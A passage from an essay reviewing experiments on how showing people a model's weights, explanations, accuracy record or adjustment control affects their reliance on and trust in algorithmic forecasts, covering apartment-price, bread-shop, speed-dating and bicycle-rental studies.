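An allocator can see that last week's sales of 2 bags lowered the forecast. If she remembers that it rained all week, she may decide that the figure is misleading and send 11 bags. She may be right, but she could find a similar reason to discount almost any week's sales, and customers may have lost interest in the bag. A model with many more inputs would give her no single number to dispute.

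In such a case, the allocator may overestimate how well she knows why customers bought fewer bags, which the formula doesn't explain. She can probably predict what a three-week average will recommend, since people can learn to predict much harder formulas. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) presents evidence that even complex algorithms can leave people with highly accurate mental models, provided that they are "available, compact, and aligned".

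It's unclear how much of the difference in the Tapestry comparison came from visibility, because the two models differed in several other ways. The machine-learning model used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays, so the two must often have recommended different quantities. The allocators also knew that their peers had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues think this reassured the allocators, and attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and a model whose workings nobody could examine. The company was also replacing the moving average, so allocators may have remembered its past mistakes.

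*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) avoided these problems by giving everyone the same algorithm. In the experiment, 609 people on Mechanical Turk ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order. Demand varied at random, between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others. In each of 30 rounds, most participants chose an order, saw the AI's recommendation, and then kept their own figure or switched to the AI's.

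Some participants received only general information about the AI. Others read why its designers had built it as they did, followed a decision tree showing step by step how it calculated an order, or did both.

| What participants learned | Took the AI's order, steady demand | Took the AI's order, erratic demand | Trust in AI at the end (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information only | 40.1% | 50.1% | 4.09 |
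| Why it works as it does | 41.7% | 50.8% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates an order | 29.9% | 46.1% | 3.93 |
| Both | 33.5% | 37.8% | 4.33 |

After adjusting for demand and for participants' initial trust in AI, the step-by-step account lowered the use of recommendations by 6.7 percentage points (p < 0.10) and the combined account lowered it by 8.7 points (p < 0.05). The design rationale on its own made almost no difference. A decision tree is closer to a list of weights than the rationale is, because it gives users a procedure they can carry out themselves. Altintas and colleagues think this is why use fell. Participants' comments suggested that those who could reproduce the recommendations came to believe they could improve on them, which the researchers call "computational overconfidence".

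Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI, and following it consistently would have raised profits by about 10% on average. Altintas and colleagues suspect that people judged the AI by how close each order came to that day's demand, although it was designed to earn the most over many days.

The researchers also suggest that overconfidence is greatest when demand is steady and the task looks easy, but the evidence is thin. The step-by-step account reduced use by 10 points with steady demand and by 4 with erratic demand. The combined account showed the opposite pattern, and neither difference was statistically significant.

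In the bread shop experiment, participants' stated trust in the AI did not match how often they used its advice. The group that saw both explanations used the AI least but reported slightly more trust in it than the black-box group. Participants facing erratic demand took the AI's advice more often than those facing steady demand, yet rated their trust a point lower. Another group, who saw the AI's running profit next to their own, reported the highest trust (4.84) but took its advice about as often as the black-box group. The experiment therefore supports the claim that showing people a model's procedure makes them follow its advice less, but not that it makes them report less trust.

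### A mood meter that read word by word

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested a linear model that showed some users its weights as colours. Their "E-meter" estimated how positive a piece of writing was by adding up weights for 600 words. The researchers had fitted these weights to about 6,200 short diary entries and their writers' mood ratings. Forty-one people on Mechanical Turk each wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience. Some saw only a gauge with the overall result, and others also saw their words coloured green for positive and orange or red for negative.

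Afterwards, participants rated how accurate the meter was. They also rated how positive their writing was and how positive the meter had judged it to be. Springer and Whittaker used the gap between these two ratings to measure how far the meter had violated a person's expectations. Their fitted equation gives the following perceived accuracy at each gap:

| Gap between own rating and the meter's | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
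|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The colours lowered perceived accuracy when the meter agreed with the writer, and raised it when the meter was far off. People who saw only the gauge judged the meter almost entirely by its result, with a correlation of −0.90 between perceived accuracy and the gap between meter and writer. For people who saw the colours, the correlation was −0.18 and not significant. Their comments show that they also judged the method. One participant complained that the meter had treated "thrilled" as very positive in the sentence "I was not thrilled". An additive model of single words can hardly avoid this error, because the weight on "thrilled" stays the same whatever word comes before it.

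In an earlier study, Springer and Whittaker saw some of their 12 students change their minds about the meter, in both directions. One student assumed that it calculated the ratio of positive to negative words, but began to doubt both this theory and the meter when the colours appeared. Another distrusted the meter when she saw only the gauge. When she saw the words, she began to make excuses for it, explaining that it had reacted to "my best friend" and missed that the friend was getting arrested.

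This is the most direct evidence that weights can undermine a theory users already hold, but it comes from a small study. Only 18 people in the larger experiment saw the colours, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign the gap between a writer's rating and the meter's. The study also measured perceived accuracy rather than reliance, because participants had no decision to make. The complaints also overlap with those about simplicity. One participant's complaint that the meter "cannot understand context" applies both to a model that works differently from how a person reads and to one that is too simple for the job.

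Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner also found that transparency can reduce trust, in an experiment where people classified texts with the help of a machine-learning tool (*Transparency and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2020).

### When users are right to follow the model less

An obvious reply is that some of these models are crude, that people who learn this should trust them less, and that disclosure is meant to have this effect.

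The reply doesn't justify the participants who discounted the ten-period average, because that model was optimal and discounting it made their forecasts worse. Still, their suspicion may have been sensible in general. Most real products have trends, seasons and promotions, which a plain average of past demand would miss. Someone who has learned this from experience will do badly in an experiment where demand varies only at random.

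Using such good models also biases the results. When the advice is the best possible, any departure from it counts as a mistake, so an experiment can easily detect harm from disclosure but has almost no way to detect a benefit. Haubitz and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest studying cases where the person and the algorithm each have information the other lacks.

Tapestry was potentially such a case. The moving average ignored holidays and promotions, so an allocator who knew a sale was about to start had good reason to raise its forecast. If allocators had overruled it only for reasons like that, their decisions should have improved. But Brown reports that where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. Some corrections were probably right, but the bad ones seem to have outweighed them.

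A designer might hope to prevent such mistakes by telling users why a simple model is good enough. Haubitz and colleagues didn't test this, because they told participants how the average worked but not that it was the best forecast for this kind of demand. The bread shop results give little reason to expect this to work, since adding the design rationale to the step-by-step account didn't restore the use of recommendations to the black-box level.

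The reply is much more convincing for the mood meter. Its model accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's mood ratings and was off by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale. When its rating matched a writer's, the match was often partly luck. People who saw only the gauge had no way to know this and rated the meter as highly accurate. Those who saw it get "thrilled" wrong gave it a lower rating, which was probably closer to its actual accuracy.

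## The case that it makes little difference: the apartment-price experiments

If seeing a model's weights makes people either more comfortable with it or more willing to overrule it, a large experiment that keeps the predictions identical should detect the change. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four such experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, and preregistered each one by recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to follow a simple model with visible weights more closely than a complicated one with hidden weights. They found no clear sign of this, and when the model made a large mistake, people who could see its weights were often worse at correcting it.

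### Two variables or eight, weights visible or hidden

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited in the United States through Mechanical Turk. About 250 people saw each of four displays: the two-variable or eight-variable model, with weights visible or hidden. Another 252 people priced the apartments without a model.

All participants, including those with a black-box model, first practised on ten flats. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate, and then learned what the flat had sold for. They then moved on to twelve new flats without sale prices. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, rated their confidence in it, and gave their own estimate of the price. The model overpriced the last two flats, which had odd layouts, so the table covers only the ten ordinary ones.

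| Display | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the prediction | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight variables, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two variables, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight variables, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
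| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the clear two-variable model were by far the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001). Showing real weights can therefore improve users' understanding of a model, which the explanations tested by Röber and colleagues did not do. But many people evidently didn't use the weights to calculate the prediction. Rounding would have put anyone who did off by at most $50,000, and the average error was $132,000. People who saw eight weights guessed worse than people who saw none.

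The planned test of reliance compared the clear two-variable model with the black-box eight-variable one. Few variables and visible weights are both supposed to make a model easier to interpret, and the first display had both while the second had neither. People's own estimates ended up $155,000 from the model's prediction with the first display and $151,000 with the second, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.5).

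However, people with the clear two-variable model rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on the five-point scale than people with the black-box eight-variable model (p < 0.001), a small effect of about 0.23 standard deviations. Judged by these ratings alone, the clearer display raised trust, although the participants' estimates showed no such effect.

Participants had plenty of room to rely more on the model. Every group with a model did much better than the group without one, but participants would have done better still by copying the predictions of the two-variable model, whose average error on these ten flats was only about $178,000.

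### Lower prices, and a different measure

New York prices might have confused people who live elsewhere, so for the second experiment the researchers divided all the prices by ten to bring them close to the US median. A bathroom now added $35,000 and a square foot $100. They recruited 750 new participants and otherwise repeated the procedure. The clear two-variable model was again the easiest to predict, and people again followed it about as closely as the black-box eight-variable model (p = 0.63).

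The difference in confidence did not replicate in the second experiment, where it was 0.07 standard deviations and not significant (p = 0.30). The researchers had no hypothesis about confidence when they ran the first experiment, so the original gap may have been due to chance. But the second experiment had only about 150 people per display, which gave it roughly an even chance of detecting a gap as large as the first one. The two experiments therefore provide only weak evidence about whether the clearer display raised stated trust.

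The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, measured the weight of advice. People estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they knew a model existed. Then, for each flat, they saw their first estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final estimate. A fifth group saw the black-box predictions labeled "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely as the group that saw them labeled "Model".

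| Display | Weight of advice | Distance of final estimate from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables, weights visible | 0.64 | $123,000 |
| Eight variables, weights visible | 0.64 | $125,000 |
| Two variables, weights hidden | 0.55 | $142,000 |
| Eight variables, weights hidden | 0.60 | $131,000 |

The planned comparison, 0.64 against 0.60, again showed no significant difference (p = 0.21). However, the paper's statistical appendix also separates the visibility of the weights from the number of variables. In that analysis, across both models, people gave more weight to the predictions when they could see the model's weights (p = 0.001). The same kind of analysis found the opposite in the first experiment, where people who could see the weights ended up about $12,000 further from the predictions (p = 0.016). The second experiment also found a difference in that direction, but it was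 not significant (p = 0.07).

The effects were small, but they changed direction between experiments. The switch to weight of advice doesn't explain the reversal, because in the third experiment people with visible weights also finished about $12,000 closer to the predictions. A difference in practice may explain it, though no experiment tested this. In the first two experiments, participants checked the model against ten sale prices before the test began. In the third, they practised on three flats without the model, so they had no record of its accuracy and the weights may have mattered more.

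In a small pilot for the third experiment, people saw the model after each flat and then moved on to the next. Those with the clear two-variable model soon began to make first estimates that were closer to predictions they hadn't yet seen (p < 0.001), apparently because they had taken $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot as facts about the market. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this a potential benefit of simple, transparent models. Neither measure of reliance would catch it, though. The weight of advice could stay the same, or even fall, while the model's influence on a user grows, because the user starts closer to the prediction.

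### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The researchers used the last two flats to test whether people could spot a mistake by the model. They had found the model's weakness by looking at its weights, and they suspected that participants who could see the weights would notice it too.

The opposite happened with the invented three-bathroom flat, which the model priced at $1.5 million. People who saw the clear two-variable model estimated $1.48 million on average, so they hardly corrected its prediction. The averages for the other three displays ranged from $1.25 million to $1.38 million. Overall, people with visible weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people with hidden weights (p = 0.003).

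Before the second experiment, the researchers changed their minds and predicted this result. It appeared again, more strongly (p < 0.001). With the prices scaled down, the model predicted $150,000 and people with the clear two-variable model estimated $146,000 on average, while the other groups averaged between $122,000 and $136,000. The result was surprising at first, but it deserves much more confidence now that it has appeared twice, the second time in the direction the researchers predicted.

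The other odd flat was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced badly. People estimated its price less accurately with a model than without one. In both experiments, those with visible weights made larger errors than those with hidden weights, yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they departed from the prediction. These findings are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the sale price and the prediction can only move away from one by moving towards the other. The three-bathroom flat is the better evidence, although nobody can say what it would have sold for.

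The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people who could see the weights corrected the predictions for both unusual apartments about as much as everyone else did (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85).

### Anchoring and information overload

To explain why the effect came and went, the researchers proposed two mechanisms.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they can see. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own price. People with the clear two-variable model could tell that three bathrooms would produce a high prediction, so they guessed high. People with a black-box model seem to have assumed that its prediction would reflect the cramped layout. They guessed too low, and seeing that low number may have helped them set their own price. In the third experiment, the number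 on the screen was the participant's own first estimate, which the model display could not have influenced.

Information overload here means that a screen full of weights and multiplications may distract people from what is odd about the flat. In the third experiment, everyone had already looked at each flat once without the weights, which gave them a better chance of noticing the bathrooms.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, used only the two-variable model and dropped the step in which people guessed its prediction. Half of the participants could see the weights and half could not. Half of each group saw a red message above the odd flats that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked people to take it into account. Participants again saw the three-bathroom flat, along with a more extreme one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the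 model predicted $1.1 million.

| Average estimate | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no message | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, message | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights priced each flat about $110,000 higher than people who didn't (p < 0.001 for both). The message removed this difference for the larger flat. For the smaller one, a gap of $50,000 remained, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The message also lowered estimates among people who couldn't see the weights, so it was useful whether or not the weights were shown.

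The harm doesn't depend on the guessing step, since it appeared in this experiment without one. The experiment also shows that a warning can reduce the harm, but it doesn't establish that overload was the cause. The researchers didn't track where people looked or ask whether they had noticed the bathrooms, and they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how people were thinking. The warning also did more than direct attention, because asking people to consider an unusual layout comes close to telling them that the price needs adjusting.

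Another possible explanation is that people came to believe the weights. Someone who has just practised with a model that adds $350,000 per bathroom may notice that a flat has three bathrooms and conclude that it must be expensive. This is plausible because people in the pilot began to use the weights as their own. A warning could counteract either this belief or inattention, so the results of the fourth experiment fit both explanations.

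Anchoring has even less direct support. Compared with the first two experiments, the third changed the number on the screen, gave people an early look at every flat and removed the practice with the model. No experiment varied these one at a time, so which one made the effect disappear is still unclear. In one version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call both parts of their account "conjectures", which seems right.

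Based on this, the researchers also suggest that a tool could flag unusual cases automatically, ask users for their own estimate before showing the model, or hide the weights until a user asks for them. The fourth experiment supports flagging, at least when the warnings are correct. The researchers chose the flats in that experiment and knew which were odd, whereas a real tool would sometimes flag ordinary cases and miss strange ones. The third experiment gives some indirect support for asking users first. None of the experiments let users open the weights on request.

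### The display that people followed least

After the fourth experiment, the researchers went back to their graphs of the first two and noticed that the clear eight-variable model had done worst on almost every measure. On ordinary flats, people shown this model were the worst at guessing its predictions. Their own estimates were also the furthest from those predictions (p = 0.018 and p = 0.012) and the least accurate. The researchers take this as further support for overload, because this display put the most information on the screen.

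The differences are small. The largest gap in accuracy between the displays was $16,000 in the first experiment, or about 1% of the average price. The researchers also picked out the comparison after seeing the results, so its p-values overstate its certainty. The third experiment doesn't show the same pattern, because the clear eight-variable model had a weight of advice of 0.64, tied for the highest of any display.

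Another difficulty for the overload account is that it has to explain both why people with visible weights followed the model too closely on the odd flats and why people with eight visible weights followed it too little on the ordinary ones. A confused user could err in either direction, but an explanation that fits both outcomes is hard to prove wrong. The researchers mention a different possibility. The eight-variable model gives a negative weight to the total number of rooms, and people may have thought that this was a mistake.

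### Better understanding without more trust

A smaller study, on graduate school admissions, found a similar split between understanding and trust. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed 199 people on Mechanical Turk an admissions algorithm. It was a linear model that used fifteen facts about each applicant, such as test scores and grades, to sort applicants into four categories from strong reject to strong accept.

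One group saw only a list of the facts that the algorithm considered. The other four groups saw applicants' profiles with the algorithm's decisions. Two of these four also saw a coloured bar showing how the weighted facts added up to the decision. Some displays let people change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed. Everyone then answered twelve questions that tested their understanding, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more, and earned a bonus for correct answers. The averages below are derived from the study's published regression results.

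| Display | Correct answers (of 12) | "I understand the algorithm" (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles, weights hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles, weights visible | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable profiles, weights hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable profiles, weights visible | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

Showing people the weights improved their answers. Letting them experiment with the profiles improved the answers more but took about five minutes longer. Neither changed their trust, and the group that understood the algorithm best trusted it about as much as the group that had seen only a list.

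People who saw the weights understood the algorithm better but didn't feel that they did, the reverse of what Schuff and colleagues found. This would help explain why trust didn't rise here, if trust depends more on feeling that you understand than on understanding. But the adjustable profiles increased that feeling without raising trust.

A simpler reason, suggested by the participants' own comments, is that seeing how much a test score counts didn't address what bothered them. One person thought the algorithm was probably reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others worried about exceptional applicants, or wanted the chance to plead their case to a human. Some people also distrusted the algorithm because Cheng and colleagues had hidden the names of a few of the facts to test understanding fairly. They did so on every display, so this can't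 have caused a difference between the groups, though it may have lowered trust in all of them.

The study is fairly weak evidence of no effect. With about 40 people per group, the margin of error on each difference in trust was roughly half a point on the seven-point scale. An effect the size of the confidence gap in the first apartment experiment would have been about 0.3 points on this scale, so the study would probably have missed it. It also recorded only what people said, because nobody had to decide whether to follow the algorithm.

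### How far the result reaches

The apartment experiments are much larger, but their failure to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The researchers chose the size of the first experiment to give an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between their two main displays. That is about a third of the typical gap between people's estimates and the model's predictions, so the experiment could miss a smaller but still useful improvement.

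The results were more precise than planned. Based on the published averages and tests, the effect of the clear two-variable display plausibly lies between bringing people about $9,000 closer to the predictions and leaving them $18,000 further away. The same calculation for the third experiment gives a change in the weight of advice between −0.02 and +0.09. These ranges rule out large effects in this setting, including a drop of almost 0.13 like the one Haubitz and colleagues found when they revealed that a forecast was an average, but a modest gain is still possible.

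These results may differ from those of that forecasting experiment partly because of what the black-box users already knew. In the forecasting experiment, the comparison group knew nothing about the algorithm. In the apartment-price experiments, people given a two-variable model with hidden weights could still see that it used only bathrooms and floor area, so they could judge it too crude without seeing the weights. Cheng and colleagues also told every group which facts the algorithm considered. Both studies therefore test the effect of showing the weights to people who already know the variables, and they provide little evidence about the effect of revealing the variables themselves.

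The participants also had little reason to study the weights. They were laypeople who received a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, regardless of how accurate their estimates were. An estate agent who prices flats for a living might interpret a weight of $350,000 per bathroom differently. Bauer et al. (2023) recruited property experts, who estimated listing prices for real German flats with either opaque or explained predictions. From this study and another with laypeople, they conclude that explanations based on a model's variables change how people weigh the available information and lead them to revise their understanding of the task. This resembles what happened in the apartment pilot, and suggests that an explanation can influence people's thinking even when their measured reliance on the model changes little.

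No direct replication of the four experiments appears to have been published by December 2026. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a related task to test how well the findings generalise. They showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, with bars for the importance of each variable, and asked which model would be more accurate. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The New York model was the right choice because the test used New York listings.

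People who saw bars taken from real linear models chose correctly 51% or 54% of the time, depending on the type of linear model. People who saw random bars scored 55%. Those who saw SHAP values scored 62%, but their advantage came entirely from one of the two versions of the data. Dinu and colleagues also found no evidence that the number of variables shown mattered, whereas it had made a large difference to how well people could predict the clear apartment model's output. The study didn't measure whether people followed a model, but its results suggest that laypeople learn little about a model's quality from its weights, which would be one reason for them not to change how much they rely on it.

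Later data could come closer to a replication. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes a dataset that Guo and colleagues published in 2025, in which 437 people each estimated the prices of twelve houses and then revised all twelve estimates with help from an AI. The order matches the third apartment experiment, and some of the AI displays included SHAP explanations. The 2026 paper uses the data to study a different question, how a system should choose which prediction and explanation to show.

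The apartment-price results apply only by analogy to tasks like classifying images, where only a very complicated model predicts well, so there is no short list of weights to show users.

Finally, everyone in the apartment experiments had to look at the model's predictions and could not choose to go without them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that people might be more willing to adopt a simple model. If so, a simple model could improve decisions even though people follow it no more closely than a complex one, because having any of the models was much better than having none. The experiments were also short, and each person took part only once. Someone who works with the same clear model for months has far more time to learn its weights than the pilot participants had, and could apply them to unusual cases where they don't hold.

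## Showing weights compared with showing accuracy or giving control

In the apartment experiments, seeing the weights didn't clearly change how closely people followed the predictions. A designer who wants people to use a good model could instead try showing them evidence of its accuracy or giving them some control over its predictions.

### Explanations and outcomes in the same experiment

Ahn and colleagues varied both the explanations and the evidence of accuracy that participants saw, first with 800 people recruited on Mechanical Turk and then with 711 on Prolific. Participants read about speed-dating couples, including how the two people had rated each other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and estimated each couple's chance of a second date. They judged twelve couples, two of them for practice, then went through the same twelve again with an AI's predictions and could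 revise their estimates. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus.

On the second pass, some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a bar chart with either a global or a local explanation. After each final answer, half of the participants learned whether the couple had wanted a second date, which Ahn and colleagues call outcome feedback.

The table shows how much each addition changed the weight of advice, in standard deviations, compared with seeing the prediction alone. Each estimate is the midpoint of the published 95% interval, which is in brackets.

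| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| Global explanation | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
| Local explanation | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

The researchers predicted that local explanations, global explanations and feedback would all raise trust. They concluded that only feedback did so reliably, and that explanations led to "no robust improvements". That may be slightly too harsh, since all four estimates for explanations are positive and fairly similar. Whether they are significant depends partly on which answers the analysis leaves out. The researchers dropped cases where someone's first estimate was already close to the AI's, and they tried several definitions of "close". Under their preregistered definition, the pooled effect across both experiments was 0.08 for local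 explanations (p = 0.041), 0.05 for global ones (p = 0.158) and 0.19 for feedback. I think explanations probably raised reliance a little, and feedback raised it two to four times as much.

The charts were also SHAP and LIME summaries of a model that combined many decision trees, not real weights. The global chart didn't show whether a variable raised or lowered the prediction.

These experiments are also relevant to a result from the apartment studies, where visible weights seemed to raise reliance only when people had no record of the model's accuracy. If people use explanations as a substitute for a track record, explanations should matter less to those who get feedback. Three of the four estimates are in that direction, but all four are compatible with no difference, so the idea remains effectively untested.

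Ahn and colleagues suggest that feedback works better because people judge machines by their results but judge other people by their intentions. A simpler possibility is that feedback shows how good the predictions are, while a chart of the variables doesn't. Participants also may not have felt much need for an explanation, since nearly every group, including those that saw no explanation, gave the AI an average rating above 4 out of 5 for being easy to understand.

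### More trust, but hardly more accuracy

The AI's predictions were better than most people's first estimates, so people who followed them more should have made smaller errors. Feedback reduced average error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment but by only about 0.05 in the second, which could be due to chance. Explanations had no detectable effect on error in either experiment.

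Part of the reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme in both directions. The share of answers that overshot the AI's prediction rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, gives an example of overshooting in which a user starts at 25%, sees that the AI predicts 50%, and moves to 75%, which is a weight of advice of 2. Because overshooting was more common, the average weight of advice rose even though more answers also moved away from the AI's prediction.

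The contradictions tended to follow bad experiences. When people moved towards the AI's prediction and then learned that their own first estimate had been better, they gave its next prediction less weight. People who got no feedback showed no such drop, since they couldn't know that the advice had made their estimates worse. Many users of an AI that is right about 79% of the time, as this one was in testing, will have this experience within ten couples.

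Overshooting is harder to judge, because its effect on accuracy depends on how one measures error. Suppose the AI predicts 76%, and 76 out of 100 such couples do want a second date. If a second date counts as 1 and no second date as 0, someone who answers 76% will be off by 0.36 on average, while someone who overshoots to 100% will be off by only 0.24. If the errors are squared, the ranking reverses, with 0.18 for the first person and 0.24 for the second. Ahn and colleagues used the unsquared error for their main results but paid participants according to the squared error. Feedback raised trust, but it made no detectable difference to the squared error in the pooled data (p = 0.92).

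### Comparing the model with oneself

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separated the effect of a model's stated accuracy from the effect of the accuracy people observe. In their first experiment, 1,994 people on Mechanical Turk predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again, and could change each answer after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. All these figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that differed in overall accuracy but gave the same answers for the forty cases in the experiment.

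During the first twenty cases, the model's stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. After everyone saw their own score so far next to the model's, which was always 80%, the stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4%. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. In a later experiment with 1,042 people, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first twenty cases right. This record clearly affected how often people switched on the next twenty cases (p < 0.001), whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

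In the first experiment, people's final answers agreed with the model more often after the score screen, even when they had been told to expect 95% accuracy and then saw 80%. Yin and colleagues think this happened because people compared the model's accuracy with their own rather than with the stated figure. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model. But when a model with a stated accuracy of 90% got only 55% right, people didn't follow it more afterwards, even if they had scored lower than it did.

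None of these participants saw the model's weights, so the study doesn't show whether seeing accuracy or seeing weights affects trust more. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kennedy and others in which people chose between descriptions of two models. Their choices depended more on stated accuracy, the amount of training data and who had made the model than on how transparent it was. People may choose differently after using the models.

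Seeing an algorithm's track record can also reduce trust in it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) describe their earlier experiments, in which people became much less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) reports a milder drop. Adoption of an unexplained algorithmic adviser rose over the first days of a simulated investment task, fell back to 54% after a visible failure on day 7, and recovered to 65% by day 10.

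These results may differ from those of Ahn and Yin because people faced different choices. In the earlier Dietvorst experiments, people had to choose either the algorithm's forecasts or their own for the whole task. In the speed-dating studies, they could decide case by case. Someone who has just seen a model make a mistake may be reluctant to let it make every decision but still willing to consult it.

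### Curves or control

Bohlen and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works could replace this kind of control. Their 280 participants each made 20 predictions of hourly bicycle rentals and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. All learned that average demand was 190 bikes and that the model was off by 80 on average, and about half also saw the model's curves.

The researchers also varied what people could do with the model. One group chose between using all its predictions unchanged and working without it. A second group had the same choice, but those who chose the model could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. A third group saw the predictions and could change them freely, so they didn't have to choose.

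Among the 180 people who had to choose, 63.9% of those who had seen the model's curves chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who hadn't (p = 0.72). Being able to adjust the predictions raised the share from 51.1% to 73.9% (p = 0.003).

Bohlen and colleagues conclude that control may matter more than transparency. The evidence that control has an effect is good, but the evidence that its effect is larger than that of transparency is weaker than the two p-values suggest. With so few people, the effect of showing the curves could plausibly range from an 11-point fall to an 18-point rise, and the effect of allowing adjustment from a 9-point to a 37-point rise. The two effects differ by 19 points, with a margin of error of about 20, so the study does not quite show that adjustment has the larger effect.

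The average errors, in bikes per hour, tell a similar story:

| | Curves visible | Curves hidden | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the model unchanged or do without it | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Adjust by up to 50 bikes, or do without it | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Adjust freely | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |
| All participants | 108.8 | 115.9 | 112.3 |

People who saw the curves made smaller errors in every row, but the overall difference of 7 bikes could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that a study would need 1,289 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference in errors this small. To have even an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.7 points in how many people choose the model, a study would need roughly 5,500 people.

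If the curves did reduce errors, they may have done so without raising anyone's trust in the model. Someone who chose not to use the model could still remember that rentals rise at certain hours and use this in their own predictions, much as people in the apartment pilot began to apply the model's weights themselves. The largest gap, 15 bikes, was in the group where the most people worked without the model. This fits the explanation, but the study didn't find that the effect of the curves differed between groups.

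### What people accept when they accept an adjustable model

The adjustment result comes from Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a standardised maths test. Participants knew which nine variables the model used and that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but they didn't see its weights.

In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. In the second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. This rose to 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% when they could adjust it by up to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can hardly correct a model that is typically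 off by 17.5, so people seem to have cared more about having some say in the forecasts than about being able to correct them.

More people choosing the model doesn't always mean much more reliance on it, because they can then adjust its forecasts. In the second study, people who could adjust by 10 percentiles ended up hardly any closer to the model's forecasts than people who had to take it or leave it (p = 0.475). People with tighter limits ended up significantly closer. All three groups that could adjust made smaller errors than the group that couldn't. The same caution applies to the bicycle study, where a shift of 50 bikes was about a quarter of average demand.

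The option to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to use another person's. In a further experiment, it raised the share of people who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%. This suggests that adjustment reduces a general reluctance to commit to someone else's judgment, which showing people a model's weights wouldn't obviously do.

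Control might also improve people's opinion of the model. In the third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who could adjust the model at first, 30% chose to use it unadjusted, compared with 12% of those who had to accept its forecasts. However, the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't found out how inaccurate they were. If people judge a model by comparing it with themselves, as Yin and colleagues suggest, this could explain part of the difference.

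### A say in how the model is built

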